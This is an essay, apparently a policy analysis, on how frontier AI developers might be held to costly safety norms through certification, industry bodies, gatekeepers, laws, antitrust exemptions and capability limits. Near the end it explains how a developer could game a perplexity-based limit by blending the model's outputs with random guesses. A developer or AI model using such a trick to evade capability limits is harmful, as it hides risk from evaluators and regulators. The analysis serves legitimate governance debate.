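Kosher certification brings in enough sales to pay for itself because strict customers care whether food is kosher and know which symbols to trust. AI customers also care about some kinds of safety. A bank that lets an AI agent move money will pay extra for a model that follows instructions, but not for a safeguard that stops strangers from using the same model to design a virus.

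Some safeguards drive customers away. Suppose a filter checks a million questions about biology, blocks the one dangerous request among them and wrongly refuses one harmless question in every thousand. It prevents one possible crime but frustrates about a thousand users, and some of them will switch to a developer with a looser filter. These users put the same kind of pressure on developers as New York's drivers put on garages.

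Anthropic has argued that competition can favour safety through a "race to the top", in which a leading developer adopts a safeguard, customers and recruits come to expect it, and rivals have to follow. Safety frameworks did spread between companies. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, but Meta's came 17 months after Anthropic's. By then governments had asked for such frameworks at the Seoul summit, so customers may have had little influence on Meta's decision.

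Imitation was faster in September 2026, when Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, including offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Critics reply that a race to the top improves the companies that want to compete on safety, but a single company that doesn't could cause a catastrophe. They are probably right about harms to outsiders. Rivals also tend to copy the cheaper safeguards, and hosting a few evaluators costs far less than withholding a finished model.

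### Inspectors with the power to expel

A trade body can enforce a costly norm by expulsion if members lose something valuable when they leave. Nuclear plants could hardly do without INPO, because insurers and the federal regulator relied on it. AI developers have an industry group too, the Frontier Model Forum. Every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to it, according to the legal website Lawfare. xAI's absence suggests that a company can do without membership.

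Several people have proposed a stronger body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. The Cato Institute explains that FINRA and its predecessors relied on people in the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel offenders, while the SEC, the federal regulator, reviewed the rules and kept control of important decisions. FINRA can enforce its rules because brokers generally must be members to deal with the public.

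A contributor to Lawfare proposed an AI version in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June, and Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis published his own plan in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House was reviewing. The SEC would oversee the new body, including its tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons. It would have this role because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers in this way (Fortune, 2026).

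Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, and the reviews could later become a condition of market access, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). While reviews were voluntary, a developer that withdrew would lose little except its reputation. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens. Axios warns that start-ups would find certification much harder than large companies would. This would give large companies an advantage over newcomers similar to the one guild masters had.

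Hassabis wants the industry to pay for the new body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which adds that the administration had not made clear how it would fund its own version. A levy of 0.1 per cent on revenue would raise about $46 million a year from Anthropic alone, if its sales continued at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. Whether a developer can choose its evaluator matters more than who pays. The Gujarat trial suggests putting the money in a common pool and assigning evaluators at random, but random assignment would help less in AI because few organisations can test the most capable models.

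Outside evaluations have so far led to few visible changes. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues (Belfer Center, November 2026), covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023. It identifies 211 adverse findings that pointed to a credible safety hazard in a particular company's models, of which 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86 per cent), the company had not publicly credited the finding with prompting a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

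The 86 per cent figure overstates how often companies did nothing, because it counts a developer as not responding if it quietly fixed a fault or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. But outsiders must rely on public evidence to judge whether inspection works, and in most cases there was none.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, argues that evaluators can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems evaluators find. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Nat Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports her argument and OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Audit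 firms that reviewed one another were lenient, partly because each feared harsh treatment in return. AI companies might be stricter, since each gains when a rival has to delay a release, but for the same reason they could exaggerate faults or use the tests to learn one another's secrets.

American law also limits how a private body can expel a member. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI standards body would probably need a similar review, which would take time. If the body had no government supervision, a developer it shut out could sue its members for an illegal boycott. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that favours such bodies, identifies antitrust law as the main limit on what they can do.

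### Chip makers, cloud companies and insurers

A gatekeeper must control something that every developer needs and have a reason to refuse those who break the rules. The makers of AI chips have that kind of control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Since 2022, the US government has used this dependence to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

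Chip companies have little reason to refuse a careless developer, because they would lose the sale. Clothing brands cut off dangerous factories in Bangladesh after more than a thousand deaths embarrassed them in front of their customers. Chip companies face less of this pressure, because few people know whose chips trained a particular model. A government could order chip makers to sell only to developers that meet a safety standard, but developers that fail it could keep using the chips they already own for years.

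A cloud company could immediately stop a training run on its servers. But Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so each would be hurting its own investment. Google also trains its own models. Hollywood's studios had a similar conflict of interest and enforced their code on film content only under outside pressure. Cloud companies also couldn't stop training runs in the data centres xAI has built for itself.

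Insurers have a motive to reward safety because they pay when something goes wrong, but they pay only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer has $1 billion of insurance. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year on average. If the developer halves the risk, the insurer saves $500,000 a year, so it can't offer a discount larger than that, even though the expected damage to everyone else falls by almost $500 million a year.

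Insurers can also refuse to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that several had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. A developer without insurance can keep operating unless the law or its customers require cover. American law requires nuclear plants to carry insurance, which gives insurers much of their influence over the plants. If AI developers had a similar duty, insurers could effectively enforce precautions against moderately large accidents, but hardly against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer too.

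### Laws that bind every developer

The tax on white-phosphorus matches worked because it applied to every American maker, officials could identify the product, and the tax was larger than what makers saved by using the phosphorus. State laws on frontier AI come closer to covering every American developer than to setting penalties larger than what a developer saves by breaking the law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Its duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further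 by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the duties cover, and about eleven minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its second-quarter rate of about $46 billion a year. If following a rule delayed a model and cost its developer $100 million, the developer would save $99 million by breaking the rule and paying the fine. Bad publicity and lawsuits could add a good deal to the cost of breaking it, but a fine of that size will not deter a company by itself.

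California's law also lets developers decide most of what they must do. A large developer has to follow its own published framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause commitment in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. Every large developer has the same duty to publish, but safeguards still cost some developers more than others.

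The European Union sets higher penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent would be about $1.4 billion. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act, so the code is more like official guidance than like the Accord on garment factories.

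The United States has no equivalent federal law. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that addresses catastrophic risks but would also override some state laws. A federal rule would prevent developers from seeking out the most lenient state, as cotton mills once did. But if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced, every developer could do less on safety.

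### Developers abroad and models anyone can download

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that an American regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). Switzerland had this problem when it banned white phosphorus matches on its own. Later bans also covered imports, so foreign producers could not use white phosphorus to undercut domestic ones in the home market.

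Governments can do the same for AI services. The European AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. A Chinese developer that wants European customers therefore has the same duties as an American one. Sacks's objection is stronger when applied to military and scientific advantage, because a country can benefit from a model it never sells abroad.

Amodei has suggested starting with the international agreements that are easiest to reach. According to ABC News, he thinks rival governments might first ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and then agree to test models before release. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. A limit on AI would be harder to verify, though, because inspectors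 could count missile silos from satellites, while a training run looks much like other work inside a data centre.

Models that anyone can download are a more difficult case. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards with a little extra training. A law can require tests before publication, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is six months, a safeguard on a closed model protects the public for about six months, until people can get the same ability from a downloadable model. That delay is still useful if defenders spend it repairing software or preparing vaccines. Because the gap is short, a long pause by the leading companies would protect the public only if the developers of downloadable models stopped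 too.

### Does antitrust law forbid a common pace?

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in September 2026, arguing that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. As evidence, they point to 12 September, when Anthropic's Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had also said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*).

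The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object only to an agreement between companies to slow down. Most lawyers would make the same distinction, but they disagree about what happens to a company that joins such an agreement.

Felstead (2026) is more pessimistic in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without examining the reasons for it, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Even if a court did examine the reasons, the engineers' case suggests that it would not accept safety as a defence.

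Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has solved the problem. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, much higher if they sign an agreement, and somewhere in between if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when everyone must stop. Notice, verification and penalties make a pause credible to rivals, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

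*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021) is more hopeful, suggesting that the engineers who build AI could adopt a professional rule against unsafe work. A court might weigh the rule's benefits before judging it, because the rule would correct a market failure and would not directly set prices or output. The paper calls this only a "colorable argument", one a lawyer could reasonably make, and does not predict that it would win. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the public debate suggests.

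These views are compatible if they apply to different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share test methods, warn one another about attacks and set technical standards without much legal risk. A binding promise to slow down together would be the most useful agreement against a race, but it is also the most likely to be illegal. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, so if a one-year pause deprived 20 million subscribers of $12 in value each, the companies could owe $720 million in damages.

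In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an exemption in a bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presented it mainly as a way for companies to share information about threats, especially from China. But the text also covers agreements to delay or limit the training and release of AI, under several conditions:

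- The companies must first notify the Justice Department of the specific risk and the restriction they plan.
- If somebody sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was virtually their only purpose.
- The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the risks overall.

The companies could start without anyone's approval. The purpose condition could be hard to meet, because a pause also saves computing costs and preserves the leaders' position. The bill would keep the notices secret from the public, so outsiders could not check whether the companies were following the plan. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill. The separate bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the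 current session ends in January 2027.

The request for an exemption has several opponents. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, according to Huamani. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a "ruse". They have reason to be suspicious. The broadcasters' limits on advertising spared viewers some interruptions but also raised the price of airtime. Similarly, a pause among today's leading AI companies could protect both the public and those companies' market shares.

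Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the government. For instance, the Justice Department can tell companies by letter whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. Altman has said OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety. Guidance should be enough for joint testing, but it would not stop subscribers or state governments from suing over a joint pause. A law that required every developer to stop at a certain point would largely remove this legal risk, as Felstead notes, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals.

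### A limit needs a measure that is hard to game

Either a law or an agreement would have to define when developers must stop. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

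Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the word that comes next a probability of one in five, its perplexity is 5, and a better model scores lower. The measure is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate and has tended to fall as models have become more capable. Developers could agree, for example, not to train a model with a perplexity below 5 until certain safeguards were ready.

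Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

A developer could game the measure by blending the model's predictions equally with random guesses among 100,000 words. If the model had given each correct word a probability of 20 per cent, blending would lower that to about 10 per cent. The perplexity would rise from 5 to about 10, and the model would appear to be well within the limit. But the order of the words would not change, so the model's first choice would be the same and it could still do everything it could before. An evaluator who received only the score would not notice the trick, though one with full access might.

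Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents because of its risks, so the limit could encourage the kind of training they had stopped. Kaplan's employer competes with OpenAI and might have done worse under this measure, but his argument does not depend on that.

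Computing power is harder to disguise because chips and electricity leave physical traces. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that were more capable than any before them. As developers learn to train more efficiently, a fixed threshold will miss more of the models it was meant to cover.

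No single number describes an AI model's abilities the way purity describes gold, so checking a limit on those abilities would require many tests, some of them secret, and evaluators who could inspect the training. Rules about conduct are easier to check, because an evaluator inside a company can tell whether its monitors were running and whether staff stopped work after an alert. For now, these rules are the safety norms that developers could most credibly promise one another to keep.

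### Who can afford to bear the cost?

INPO's members were mostly local monopolies, which helped by sheltering their profits from competition. The few companies that can train the most capable AI models compete hard, and some lose a great deal of money. OpenAI's reported quarterly loss in 2026 was almost twice its revenue. It depends on investors who expect growth, so a long pause could threaten its funding. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. It could pay for years of caution, but its profits don't give its managers a reason to hold back.

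Safety work that pays for itself, such as better security, does not need such a cushion and will probably continue however intense competition becomes. But developers stop spending on it once the next dollar would protect only other people, so a developer may protect its model weights from theft while spending too little on preventing misuse.

Accepted loss depends on people who would rather earn less than break the norm. By early August 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed the petition for a way to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The next month, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the technology, and within days the industry's leaders called for a slower pace. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company has reason to listen when they threaten to leave. But a researcher who resigns can no longer object from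 inside, and the company may hire a replacement with fewer scruples. Staff will also lose influence if AI systems take over more of their research.

Some developers have tried to design their governance so that the company will accept losses. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic can choose most of its directors, but the company still dropped its pause commitment. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he returned within a week. The board had cited doubts about his candour, not a particular safety rule, so the episode is only indirect evidence about safety norms. It suggests that a board can't easily impose losses on staff and investors who are free to leave.

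That pressure will grow if the companies sell shares to the public. ABC News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were moving towards very large share offerings, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. The delay is a sacrifice for a company that needs money, but it is temporary.

| Mechanism | Fit for frontier AI developers | Main reason |
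|---|---|---|
| Buyer premium | Good for harms to customers, poor for harms to outsiders | Customers pay for reliable models but gain little from safeguards that protect strangers |
| Expulsion | Poor now, fair if the law requires membership | A developer can leave today's industry group and keep selling |
| Gatekeeper | Fair, if governments give the orders | Chip makers have the control but no commercial reason to refuse a careless developer |
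| Uniform legal duty | The best available, though still weak | It can bind every company that sells in a market, but American fines are tiny and downloaded models escape it |
| Sheltered profits | Fair for Google, poor for OpenAI | Some developers lose money and depend on impatient investors |
| Self-paying norm | Good, but narrow | Security and reliability bring in money, while withholding a model usually loses it |
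| Accepted loss | Fair for short pauses, poor for long ones | Staff and owners can make sacrifices, but rivals and new investors need not |
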